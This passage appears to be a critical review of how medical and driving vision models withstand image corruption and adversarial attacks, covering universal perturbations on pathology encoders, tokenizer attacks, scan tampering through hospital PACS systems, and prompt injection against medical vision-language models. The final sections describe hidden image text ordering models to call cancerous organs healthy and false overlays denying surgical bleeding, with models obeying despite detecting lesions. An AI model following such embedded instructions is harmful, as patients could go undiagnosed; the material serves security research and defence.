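For segmentation, Cui and colleagues adapted MedSAM and SAM-Med2D to outline skin lesions, polyps, brain tumours, and the optic disc and cup in images of the eye. They scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The table gives the average loss of IoU under the general corruptions.

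| Part trained | MedSAM | SAM-Med2D |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Encoder only | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Decoder only | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Decoder and prompt encoder | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Adapters | not tested | 0.029 |
| LoRA | 0.025 | 0.051 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that LoRA degrades nearly twice as much as full fine-tuning, based on overall averages of 0.048 and 0.025. Most of that gap comes from SAM-Med2D, where LoRA lost 2.7 times as much under the general corruptions, compared with 1.2 times for MedSAM. LoRA's disadvantage with MedSAM comes entirely from the optic disc and cup, which are in one collection of eye images. On skin lesions, brain tumours and polyps, the LoRA version of MedSAM lost less than the fully tuned one.

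Full fine-tuning still looks like the better choice, because the LoRA models were less accurate before any corruption was applied. On brain tumours, MedSAM scored 0.762 with LoRA and 0.878 with full fine-tuning. The general corruptions lowered the LoRA score by 0.014 to 0.748 and the full fine-tuning score by 0.022 to 0.856. The fully tuned version scored higher on corrupted scans in all ten combinations of model and task.

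The LoRA models may have been undertrained, given their low clean scores. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate and 50 epochs for all their segmentation fine-tuning, but LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. If the LoRA models were undertrained, part of the gap comes from the training settings rather than LoRA itself.

They also state that the fine-tuning strategy "dominates" robustness, which their own averages make doubtful. Across models and strategies, the average loss was 2.6 times as high on endoscopy images of polyps (0.050) as on brain MRI (0.019), while the ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning was 1.9. The strategy did matter more as the corruption got worse, with LoRA's average loss rising from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high severity. They also found that 9 of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medical imaging, but that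 is a smaller share than in the whole benchmark, where 28 of the 40 types are.

Actual attacks give the ranking some support. In transfer experiments by Zheng and colleagues, LoRA models tended to be somewhat easier to fool than fully tuned ones. Those models classified general image collections, though, so the claim that LoRA makes a medical model easier to attack combines results from two studies, neither of which tested it directly.

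### Drops, remaining accuracy and guessing

The VLMs answered questions about medical images without fine-tuning. Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy fell by 36.1 points, from a clean accuracy of 67.0% to 30.9%, a relative drop of 54%. GPT-4o-mini lost only 12% of its clean accuracy, falling from 50.0% to about 44%. GPT-4o-mini therefore had the smaller absolute and relative drops and the higher remaining accuracy.

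The three measures can rank models differently. When Cui and colleagues adapted SAM-Med2D to outline polyps, the version with adapters fell from 0.801 to 0.739 on corrupted images, and the LoRA version fell from 0.628 to 0.580. LoRA looks more robust by absolute drop (0.048 against 0.062), but the relative drops are nearly equal (7.6% against 7.7%). The adapter version still scored higher on corrupted images, which would matter most to a clinic that has to use them.

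Guessing complicates the comparison further. If every question had four possible answers, random guessing would score 25%. Gemini's clean score would then be 42 points above chance and its corrupted score about 6, a loss of 86% of its margin over chance. GPT-4o-mini would go from 25 points above chance to 19, a loss of 24%. A model that guessed from the start would lose nothing and rank as the most robust.

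The three medical VLMs lost fewer than 8 points each, and MedGemma lost only 3.1. This does not show that medical training made them stable, because GPT-4o-mini, a general model, lost about as little. Gemini was the only outlier among the five models. MedFM-Robust also does not compare MedGemma with Gemma, the general family it comes from, or LLaVA-Med with LLaVA.

Gemini's figure needs some caution. Cui and colleagues report that the most damaging corruptions, motion blur and Gaussian blur, lowered accuracy on these questions by around 8 points. If that were an average over the five models, Gemini's loss alone would contribute 7.2 points, and the other four models' losses would push the average above 8. The two figures therefore probably cover different models or severity levels.

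Captioning appeared very robust, with losses below 0.02 on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on broad features that survive corruption. A less flattering explanation is that a model can keep much of its BLEU score by writing stock radiology phrases, whatever the image shows.

The largest losses came in visual grounding, where the model draws a box around a finding. MedGemma fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and its successor MedGemma-1.5 from 69.2% to 29.0%. The general models scored between 0% and 10% before any corruption, so their scores could not fall far. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning improves skill but reduces robustness, since the medical models were fine-tuned with LoRA for this task but not for the others.

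However, the task changed along with the fine-tuning method. A box counts as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, so a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 turns a right answer into a wrong one. A multiple-choice answer can stay correct despite a similar loss of precision. Separating the effects of task and fine-tuning method would require repeating the test with full fine-tuning on grounding, or LoRA on question answering.

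### Driving models with little accuracy to lose

The best-known comparison of general and driving VLMs under attack has the same problem. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao et al., 2024) attacked the general model LLaVA-v1.6 and four driving VLMs using ten-step white-box PGD with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA and two of the driving models on five sets of questions about driving scenes, before and after the attack.

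| Questions | LLaVA-v1.6 | Dolphins | EM-VLM4AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes-QA | 43.9% → 1.7% | 42.5% → 3.1% | 30.0% → 28.4% |
| NuScenes-MQA | 66.8% → 0.1% | 74.7% → 6.1% | 48.2% → 48.4% |
| DriveLM-NuScenes | 73.6% → 0.0% | 27.7% → 0.8% | 20.0% → 22.6% |
| LingoQA | 65.7% → 0.0% | 62.3% → 0.0% | 51.5% → 12.8% |
| CoVLA-mini | 69.8% → 2.4% | 56.2% → 3.2% | 25.3% → 13.1% |

An attack on EM-VLM4AD, a small driving model, left accuracy slightly higher on two of the five sets and only 1.6 points lower on a third. Hua and colleagues credit the model with superior resilience, but an attacker who has the weights and searches for harmful changes should do more damage than this. Either the search failed or the model's answers hardly depended on the picture.

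In a second experiment, Hua and colleagues used a different general model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, to make altered images and showed them to all the VLMs. EM-VLM4AD's accuracy matched its clean accuracy to the second decimal place on three of the five sets, which suggests that the altered images did not change its answers there. The LingoQA result shows that a strong enough attack can still change them. *AutoTrust* states in its summary that smaller models are more fragile, but EM-VLM4AD, with 738 million parameters, was the smallest model in the white-box test and lost the fewest points on four of the five sets.

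Apart from EM-VLM4AD, the driving models had no clear advantage. Dolphins collapsed almost as completely as LLaVA. DriveLM-Agent kept between 10% and 20% accuracy, but it started lower than LLaVA on every set.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar pattern without an attacker when they added glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion to driving images. On 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA, glare lowered the general model Qwen3.5-9B's score from 42.1% to 29.5%. The driving model DriveFusionQA started at 35.3% and rose by 1 to 2.4 points under every corruption, gains small enough to be due to chance.

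DriveFusionQA was therefore more accurate than Qwen in glare, but its confidence became less informative. Mammen and colleagues measured this by the AUC, which here is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Glare lowered DriveFusionQA's AUC from 61.6% to 54.9%. A car that used the model's confidence to decide when to slow down would have lost most of that signal, even though the model's accuracy looked stable.

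The choice of questions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On questions from French driving-theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points under any corruption. Those questions require knowledge of driving rules as well as the scene and offer two to four answers, so a model can often do reasonably well without seeing the road clearly. Alpamayo 1.5 barely changed on the theory questions but lost between 2.6 and 6.4 points on NuScenes-QA, where it had the highest score of the five models without corruption.

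Neither study includes the base model on which a driving model was built. Mammen and colleagues tested a Qwen model, but it is from a later generation than Qwen3-VL, on which Alpamayo 1 builds. Dolphins and its base, OpenFlamingo, have both been attacked, but in different studies. Hu and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo through a public CLIP encoder, with half the budget used on Dolphins and different questions, so the difference between the two results would not isolate the effect of the driving data.

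### General and medical CLIP

CLIP should allow a closer comparison, because its medical versions share its basic design. In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) attacked two general CLIP models and two medical ones, PubMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. They paired each of 5,000 radiology images with a randomly chosen target image from another collection, then used PGD to alter the radiology image so that its embedding moved towards the target's. If the attack works, the altered image should match the target's caption better than the original image did.

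The similarity score rose on all four models, including from 0.253 to 0.384 for the larger general CLIP, from 0.182 to 0.347 for PubMedCLIP, and from 0.174 to 0.312 for BioMedCLIP. The larger general CLIP ended with the highest score, but PubMedCLIP had the largest rise, so the ranking depends on whether vulnerability is judged by the final score or the increase. Each model also measures similarity among its own embeddings, so a rise of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in two models. The scores don't measure how many diagnoses would change.

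Han and colleagues also call the attack white-box, but it may not have been, because they describe computing the alterations on a general CLIP model. If they tested every model on those altered images, the medical models faced only a transfer attack, and an attacker with the medical weights could have done more damage. The experiment is good evidence that medical CLIP models remain vulnerable to attack, but it can't establish whether they are more or less robust than general ones.

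*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports BioMedCLIP's error rate on clean and corrupted images as a percentage of general CLIP's. On one dataset, this ratio was 364% on clean images and 372% on corrupted ones, so BioMedCLIP was already much worse at that task and corruption barely widened the gap. On another, the ratio fell from 79% on clean images to 68% on corrupted ones, so the medical model's advantage grew under corruption. On most of the others, the ratio hardly changed.

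### Changing only the training data

The best-controlled comparisons use older convolutional networks. Researchers can pretrain one copy of an architecture such as ResNet50 on ImageNet's everyday photographs and another on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Any difference in robustness then comes from the pretraining rather than the network's design.

*Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to measure how far small changes to a scan moved the embeddings of two such networks. Cosine similarity is 1 if the embedding keeps its direction. The scans were thyroid and breast ultrasounds and knee MRIs.

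| Change to the scan | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.831 | 0.971 |
| Contrast | 0.981 | 0.920 |
| Intensity × 0.8 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Intensity × 1.2 | 0.994 | 0.973 |

With the architecture fixed, radiology training made the network more robust to noise but less robust to changes in brightness or contrast. This may be because differences in brightness often carry medical information in a scan, so a network trained on scans learns to respond to them.

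A stable embedding isn't necessarily useful. Fang and colleagues also tested BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain MRI with a different architecture. The similarity of its embeddings was at least 0.997 under every change, yet classifiers built on it had the lowest AUC of the five encoders on all four diagnostic tasks. The researchers attribute much of this stability to preprocessing that rescales the brightness of each image.

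Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, studied a different weakness, reliance on a feature that merely accompanies a disease. They fine-tuned the same networks, pretrained on either ImageNet or RadImageNet, to find lung masses. In some training sets, they added a small tag to the corner of the scans that showed a mass. They tested the models on scans where only the healthy patients had the tag.

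On ordinary test scans the two versions performed about equally well. On the reversed CT scans, the AUC of the ImageNet version fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the link between tag and disease in training grew stronger. The AUC is the probability that a scan with a mass gets a higher score than one without, so 0.02 means the model's scores depended almost entirely on the tag and not on the lung. The RadImageNet version's AUC fell to 0.22, still far worse than guessing. When the feature linked to disease was a slight smoothing of the image, the RadImageNet version did much better, falling from 0.83 to 0.6 while the ImageNet version fell from 0.7 to 0.01.

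Medical training helped less on kinds of images it had not covered. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, and on X-rays both versions relied heavily on added noise. Juodelyte and colleagues found similar results with three other convolutional networks but did not test transformers, which most current foundation models use.

For transformers, the closest comparison is between DINOv2 and RAD-DINO, a version specialised in chest X-rays. *From Adults to Children* (2026), which examines how models developed on adult X-rays perform on children, includes both with the same architecture and size. It reports that RAD-DINO's AUC on children stayed close to 80% whether the researchers trained only a linear head, part of the model or all of it. DINOv2 behaved differently with a linear head, which is consistent with a benefit from X-ray training. But the two models also had different training objectives, so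 the researchers do not attribute the difference to the X-rays. BioViL-T, another medical model, lost the most of all the models with a linear head.

None of these controlled comparisons tests adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) tests them, but it compares ImageNet pretraining with random starting weights, not with medical pretraining. On eye and radiology images, transfer attacks did more damage when the attacker's and target's models had both started from ImageNet weights than when both had started from random weights. This held even when the two models had different architectures.

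The effect was reversed on pathology images, where ImageNet pretraining had not improved accuracy. Shared general pretraining therefore seems to help an attacker mainly when the medical model has benefited from it. This modestly supports training pathology encoders from scratch, but the experiments predate the current encoders.

Medical fine-tuning alone does not protect a model from adversarial attack. The baseline VLMs in *SafeMed-R1* (2025), which were fine-tuned in the ordinary way, fell to about 25–26% accuracy under PGD. None of these studies ran the same white-box attack on both LLaVA-Med and LLaVA, or on both Dolphins and OpenFlamingo, so it remains unknown whether the specialised model in either pair is easier or harder to attack. Such a test would need questions that both models answer well on clean images, since otherwise the weaker model could again look robust because it had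 little accuracy to lose.

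## Attacks on medical image encoders

To attack a medical image encoder, someone has to feed it an altered image. A CT scan passes through several computers between the scanner and the model, and where an attacker alters it determines who else will see the change.

### Where someone could alter a scan

Hospitals store and share scans through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), in which a central server receives images from the scanners, archives them, and sends them to radiologists' workstations. The DICOM standard defines both the image format and how the machines exchange images. An attacker could alter an image on the network between scanner and server, in the archive, on a workstation, or on its way to the model, which may run in a cloud service.

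An attacker who alters an image before it reaches the archive has to keep the change subtle, because the altered image reaches both the radiologist and the model. *Jekyll* (2021), a study of image tampering, assumes a compromised PACS and allows for a clinician, an algorithm or both reading the altered image. An attacker who alters the image between the archive and the model has little reason to keep the perturbation small, because nobody looks at that copy. With that much access, the attacker could send the model another patient's scan instead.

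In a test at a working hospital, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019, *CT-GAN*) covertly connected a small device to a CT scanner's network link and used it to intercept and alter scans. They also note that attackers could be insiders or visitors with physical access, or could get in through servers open to the internet. A search engine for connected devices listed 1,849 DICOM servers at the time.

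Many systems are still exposed. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, scanned the internet in October 2025 and found 1,780 DICOM services with flawed authentication. Across DICOM and two other medical protocols, 94.4% of the exposed systems did not support encrypted connections. The DICOM standard defines encryption and digital signatures, which could reveal a changed image, but requires neither. The researchers' decoy server received 3,425 DICOM requests over nine months. Most only checked that the server was answering, and some came from known scanning services.

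Flawed authentication can let outsiders read patient data. They would also need write access at the right moment to replace an image before a model processes it, and these counts do not measure that access.

Mirsky and colleagues used a generative network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and called 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. A lung-screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered, but it was arguably reading the altered images correctly, since the radiologists mostly saw the same thing. An adversarial example, by contrast, leaves the right diagnosis visible to a human reader.

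### One pattern against seven pathology models

Developers trained pathology encoders such as UNI2-h and Virchow2 separately, so an attack built on one might not work on another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* with an attack called UTAP, a single noise pattern of 224 × 224 pixels (the size of one tile) that the attacker adds to every tile.

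The search for the pattern used 900 tiles, 100 from each of nine classes in a colorectal cancer collection, such as fat, mucus, muscle and tumour. It solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(x_i+\delta),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

where f is the encoder, the xᵢ are the N tiles, and δ is the pattern they all share. As in other embedding-distance attacks, the formula needs no labels.

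A version of PGD updated the pattern on five tiles at a time, taking 1,800 steps of about a ninth of a grey level each over ten passes through the tiles. The perturbation limit was ε = 20 on the 0–255 scale, two and a half times the limit Hu and colleagues used against CLIP. The search took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using the full collection of 100,000 tiles did not make the pattern significantly more effective.

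A pattern found this way might exploit quirks of one encoder, so Wang and colleagues changed how the search computes its gradients. They masked random parts, which stops the pattern from depending on a few regions. They also applied "attention dropping", which reduces the influence of attention, the mechanism a vision transformer uses to combine information from different squares of an image. Each encoder relates distant squares in its own way, but encoders seem to process individual squares more similarly. Without the two measures, the pattern did more damage to the encoder it was built on and less to the others. As the step size increased, the damage to UNI2-h kept rising, but the damage to the other encoders peaked at a middle setting.

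To measure the effect, the researchers trained a linear classifier on clean embeddings from each of seven encoders, then added the pattern to tiles from a separate group of 50 patients. A pattern built on UNI2-h reduced that model's accuracy to 12.27%. Without further adjustment, the same pattern reduced accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-GigaPath, an encoder trained on whole-slide data.

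Random guessing among nine classes would score about 11%, so UNI2-h kept almost no useful accuracy, while Prov-GigaPath still scored more than four times as high as chance. Random noise within the same limit hardly affected any of the seven models. Patterns built on each of the other encoders also transferred to every other model, to varying degrees.

An attacker can also build patterns for narrower targets. Wang and colleagues used the labels to make a separate perturbation for each tile, which cut accuracy on those tiles from 97.37% to zero but left accuracy on other tiles at 95%. A pattern made for one tissue class cut accuracy on new tiles of that class to 29.80%. The universal pattern lowered accuracy on unseen tiles more than either of these, but the attacker could not control which wrong answer appeared. On UNI2-h, it spread the classifier's confidence across the wrong classes.

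The pattern was less effective on six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection that the search had not used. Accuracy fell by about 20% across the models, whereas UNI2-h's accuracy on colorectal tissue had collapsed almost completely. A 20% drop is still a serious loss from a pattern that can be reused without extra work.

None of these tests measures slide-level diagnosis. If a classifier mistakes fat for mucus in one tile, the error may not matter to the patient. Wang and colleagues expect slide-level models to fail too, because these models pool the corrupted tile embeddings. This is plausible, since the same pattern affects every tile and its effects may not average out. But a pooling head might rely on features that the pattern leaves intact, and the attack might reach only some tiles. An attacker who altered the slide before the laboratory divided it into tiles might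 also need to know where the tile boundaries would be, because the pattern tends to line up with the grid of squares inside the encoder.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack could compromise even proprietary, regulated diagnostic systems. Their tests support this conclusion only for tile classifiers built on the seven public encoders. A finished product adds its own preprocessing and slide-level head, which could weaken the attack.

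### Why changing every token can be harmless

Some medical models use a discrete image tokenizer, which converts an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as language models split text into tokens. The tokenizer computes an embedding for each part of the image, then replaces each embedding with the nearest code. An attack "flips" a token when it pushes the embedding across the boundary between two codes.

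For example, suppose the codes are whole numbers and one part of a scan has an embedding of 4.4, which the tokenizer rounds to 4. An attack that moves the embedding to 4.6 flips the token to 5, and one that moves the embedding to 9.1 flips it to 9. Both attacks flip one token, but the second changes the information much more.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, separated these two effects. Their main attack pushes each embedding towards the nearest boundary and keeps pushing after it crosses. A control version gains nothing more from a token once it has flipped. Neither version uses labels. The researchers tested four tokenizers on 256 images each of chest X-rays, retinas and skin lesions. The table shows the average AUC for a simple classifier applied directly to the tokens.

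| Tokenizer | No attack | Attack stops after the flip | Attack keeps pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| UniTok | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
| MedITok | 0.919 | 0.868 | 0.239 |
| FSQ | 0.855 | 0.764 | 0.769 |

The number of flipped tokens is a poor measure of an attack's harm. On MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, both attacks flipped about 99% of the tokens, but the AUC collapsed only when the attack continued to shift the embeddings, which then moved more than twice as far.

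Distance does not fully explain the harm either. On VQ-16, the continued push also roughly doubled the distance, but the AUC barely fell. Distance can help compare attacks on the same tokenizer, but not how vulnerable different tokenizers are. FSQ, which rounds numbers instead of using a learned list of codes, did not show the pattern.

The perturbations were tiny, limited to 2/255. This is either one or two grey levels, depending on which of the study's two descriptions of the pixel scale is correct.

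Damage also depended on whether the system classified the tokens directly or first decoded them back into an image and classified that. An attack that used the diagnosis labels and the gradients of the full decoding and classification chain lowered the chain's AUC to 0.013 or less on all four tokenizers. The same altered images left the AUC at 0.74 to 0.78 when a classifier used the tokens directly. On MedITok, the label-free attack that kept pushing did less damage when the decoded images were classified, with an AUC still at 0.923. A developer who tested only one of these routes could badly misjudge the tokenizer's robustness.

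MedITok was trained on medical images and has the same architecture as UniTok, which was trained on general images, so the pair offers a rare test of whether medical training affects vulnerability to attack. MedITok was slightly more accurate on clean images but lost 0.680 of AUC under the label-free attack, compared with 0.186 for UniTok. MedITok lost more on all three kinds of image. Loughzali and colleagues caution that other differences in training may have contributed, and they give no confidence intervals. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but one pair of models can't show that medical training generally makes encoders more vulnerable to attack.

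The researchers also attacked a variant of LLaVA-Med that uses MedITok as its image encoder. They took 20 images from each of the three collections and asked three questions about each image. Before the attack, the model correctly answered 99 image–question pairs about the type of image or part of the body. At the largest budget, 8/255, the main attack left only 1% of these answers correct, while the control attack left 98% correct even though it also flipped every token. At 2/255, the main attack already flipped almost all tokens, but 59% of the answers were still correct.

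There is less evidence on diagnoses. Before the attack, the model correctly assessed 17 retinas and 16 skin lesions. At the largest attack budget, it found disease in all seven healthy retinas and missed it in three of the ten diseased ones. It called all six malignant lesions benign but only two of the ten benign lesions malignant. It therefore answered "diseased" for 14 of the 17 retinas and "benign" for 14 of the 16 lesions. This looks more like a model giving a default answer because it could no longer use the image than like an attack steering each diagnosis. The chest X-rays could not be used to test the attack's effect on diagnosis because the model answered "no" to the pneumonia question for all 20 before any attack.

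### Noise and brightness on chest X-rays

*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) covers four encoders trained with another method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). During training, the model sees part of an image and predicts the embedding of the hidden part rather than its pixels. Three of the encoders, CheXWorld, X-WIN and RadJEPA, learned from medical images, and the fourth, I-JEPA, learned from everyday photographs.

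Mansur and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a small predictor and classifier on each, using 78,468 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They tested two black-box attacks on 1,000 other X-rays. SPSA makes small random changes to the image and uses the model's output to estimate which direction of change worsens the prediction most. The Boundary Attack starts with a change large enough to flip the prediction, then shrinks it while keeping the prediction wrong. The table gives the average AUC at the highest setting of each test.

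| Change to the X-ray | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SPSA | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Brightness × 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Contrast × 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

I-JEPA's performance fell the most under the attacks and noise, while the medical encoders' performance fell more when the brightness or contrast of the X-rays increased. Fang and colleagues found a similar split between convolutional networks trained on radiology images and those trained on everyday photographs. The JEPA encoders are vision transformers, so the pattern may depend more on the training images than on the architecture.

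The attack results provide little evidence of how these encoders would cope with a capable attacker. The Boundary Attack had only 80 queries per image, which left little room to shrink a large initial change. That may be why it affected I-JEPA about as much as plain noise did. Mansur and colleagues chose black-box attacks because outsiders usually can't see inside a deployed system. However, three of the four encoders came from public releases, so an attacker could download them and run an embedding-distance attack.

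The models also had low accuracy before the attacks, which left little room for it to fall. CheXWorld, for example, had an AUC of only 0.58. The small heads may partly explain this, because a new linear classifier on I-JEPA's embeddings reached 0.75 in a separate test, compared with 0.65 for the head used in the attack tests. X-WIN's original weights were not public, so Mansur and colleagues trained their own version on a smaller set of CT scans, and the published model might behave differently.

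### Changing an X-ray through a text prompt

Limiting how much each pixel can change keeps the alterations small but does not ensure that they look like anything an X-ray machine would produce. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) instead used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to redraw the whole X-ray.

The attack first compresses the X-ray into Stable Diffusion's internal format and adds noise. Stable Diffusion then removes the noise, guided by a prompt that describes a chest X-ray and contains an artificial word with no fixed meaning. A disease classifier reads the resulting image. The attack adjusts the processing of the prompt to make the classifier err, without changing the image generator or the classifier. It repeats this process and keeps the image closest to the original among those that fool the classifier.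 The attacker needs the classifier's gradients, so this is a white-box attack even though it works through text.

On a test for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the attack lowered the AUC of three convolutional classifiers from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. When the classifiers had to detect many diseases, AUC fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. The altered images had an average structural similarity of 0.908 with the originals, compared with 0.812 for PGD.

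Pal and colleagues conclude that their attack is stronger and harder to see than PGD, but PGD looks weak in their tests. In the atelectasis test, it lowered one classifier's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745. When Loughzali and colleagues attacked their medical classifiers directly with PGD, AUC fell to 0.00 at every budget they tried. The redrawing attack may therefore have outperformed a poorly tuned version of PGD.

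Stable Diffusion could also lose diagnostic detail just by compressing and redrawing an X-ray. To measure how much of the damage came from the attack, the researchers would need to redraw the same X-rays with an ordinary prompt, but their results table doesn't include this comparison.

One clinician compared the original and altered images and gave both the same reading for 95.9% of pairs in the atelectasis test, but only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed the visible evidence of disease, so the classifier's new answer might not be an error. The three targets were ordinary classifiers, so these results don't establish that the attack works on a foundation model.

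### Counting successful transfers

Researchers need a sound measure of attack success before they can say which architectures share weaknesses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) compared success rates with three measures of how much an attack changes the image. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on pathology, skin, eye and chest images, using seven attacks and five budgets, 3,500 combinations in all.

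Attacks built on one transformer succeeded against another 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, compared with 72.0% to 82.4% for attacks between convolutional networks. Success had almost no correlation with visible distortion. Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255 increased the success rate between convolutional networks only from about 75.5% to 79.0%.

The design of the experiment may explain these results. All seven models used weights learned from everyday photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not fine-tune them on the medical images. They also counted every misclassified image as a successful attack. A model that had never learned the nine tissue classes in the pathology images might get only about one in nine right by chance, so the "success rate" would be about 89% before any attack, and a stronger attack could hardly raise it.

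Wang and colleagues started with classifiers that were about 97% accurate and found that attacks did more damage as the budget increased on all seven pathology models, so the flat success rates are probably an artefact. The advice to report image distortion along with success is still sensible, because an invisible change and an obvious one could produce the same success rate.

Curl and colleagues also found that an attack combining several models transferred best, with a success rate of 92.3%. However, the attack combined gradients from all the models in a family, apparently including the target model, so it was not a true black-box test. They did not test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, so we can't tell from their figures whether a hospital would be safer using a different architecture from the attacker's.

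### Shared weaknesses and architectural ones

Strong white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights, have succeeded against models from every training method that researchers have tested them on. The vulnerable models include SAM, CLIP, the pathology encoders and medical tokenizers. Convolutional classifiers are also vulnerable, so avoiding transformers would not remove the problem.

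The evidence that one fixed pattern can disable separately trained medical models is narrower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pathology encoders have converged on similar ways of representing tissue. But the encoders are also all vision transformers, which split images into small squares, and the researchers designed their search for UTAP for that architecture. They left convolutional networks to future work. Shared training data, methods or architecture could each explain why the pattern transfers. For now, replacing UNI2-h with Virchow2 is unlikely to give a laboratory much protection.

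The weakness to brightness and contrast seems to come mainly from training on medical images, since it appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers. The collapse after attacks on tokens depends more on design. It was worst in MedITok and UniTok, which describe each part of an image with several codes, while VQ-16, which uses one, barely changed. But MedITok and UniTok differed greatly from each other despite sharing that design, so training must matter too.

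## Misleading text and images in medical vision-language models

Text can cause a medical vision-language model to make errors, and anyone can write it, whereas attacking an image encoder requires computing a perturbation. The text may be in the user's question, in a report that accompanies the scan, or in the image itself, where scanners and endoscopy systems often print settings and patient details. The language model has no dependable way to separate its instructions from the material it should examine.

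A model might report a healthy liver when a CT scan shows a liver tumour. It may have given a common answer without using the image. It may have followed an instruction embedded in the image to call the liver healthy, or treated a false caption there as evidence. Or it may have relied on a user's suggestion that the scan was normal.

Accuracy can help distinguish these failures. On questions with two possible answers, a model that guesses without using the image gets about half right, while one that always follows false text gets almost none right, because the text always points to the wrong answer. A model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows is harder to recognise, so a good test includes both false statements that a disease is present and false statements that it is absent.

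### Hidden orders in cancer images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether an embedded instruction could make a model overlook cancer. They used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions. Nine images showed the liver (CT, MRI and ultrasound), and the rest were skin photographs, endoscopy images and microscope images of tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. The embedded instruction told the model to name the organ but describe it as healthy.

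They put this order in the prompt, in the image, or in a separate image shown just before the patient's. The table gives the share of answers that missed the lesion.

| Model | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were written in tiny letters or in dark grey on black, so a person could barely see them. Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, these worked about as well as large, clear text. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of lesions with low-contrast text, compared with 69% with clear text, probably because it could not read the faint instructions. A model that reads faint text better may therefore be easier to attack this way.

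Models sometimes obeyed the order even though they had detected the lesion. Clusmann and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if it reported no disease but added that the model was ignoring disease as instructed, since this would alert a doctor. A reminder to follow the highest ethical standards lowered the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. The reminder did not protect the other three models, and neither did a second copy of the model acting as supervisor.

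The results come from only 18 patients, although the researchers repeated each query three times. Every patient had cancer, so the experiment could not test whether an injected instruction would also make a model report cancer in a healthy organ.

### False readouts in surgical video

All four models date from 2024. In February 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers tested newer ones on 100 short clips from keyhole surgery and colonoscopy (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*). The tasks included detecting bleeding, polyps or a needle left in the patient, recognising the stage of an operation, and rating the surgeon's skill.

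This time the injected text was a false statement rather than an order, placed either in the prompt or in a small box in the corner of the video. For the bleeding task, the text in the box was a claim that a detection system was active and had found no bleeding. The table shows average accuracy over all the tasks.

| Model | No injection | False statement in prompt | Box in first frame only | Box throughout |
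|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

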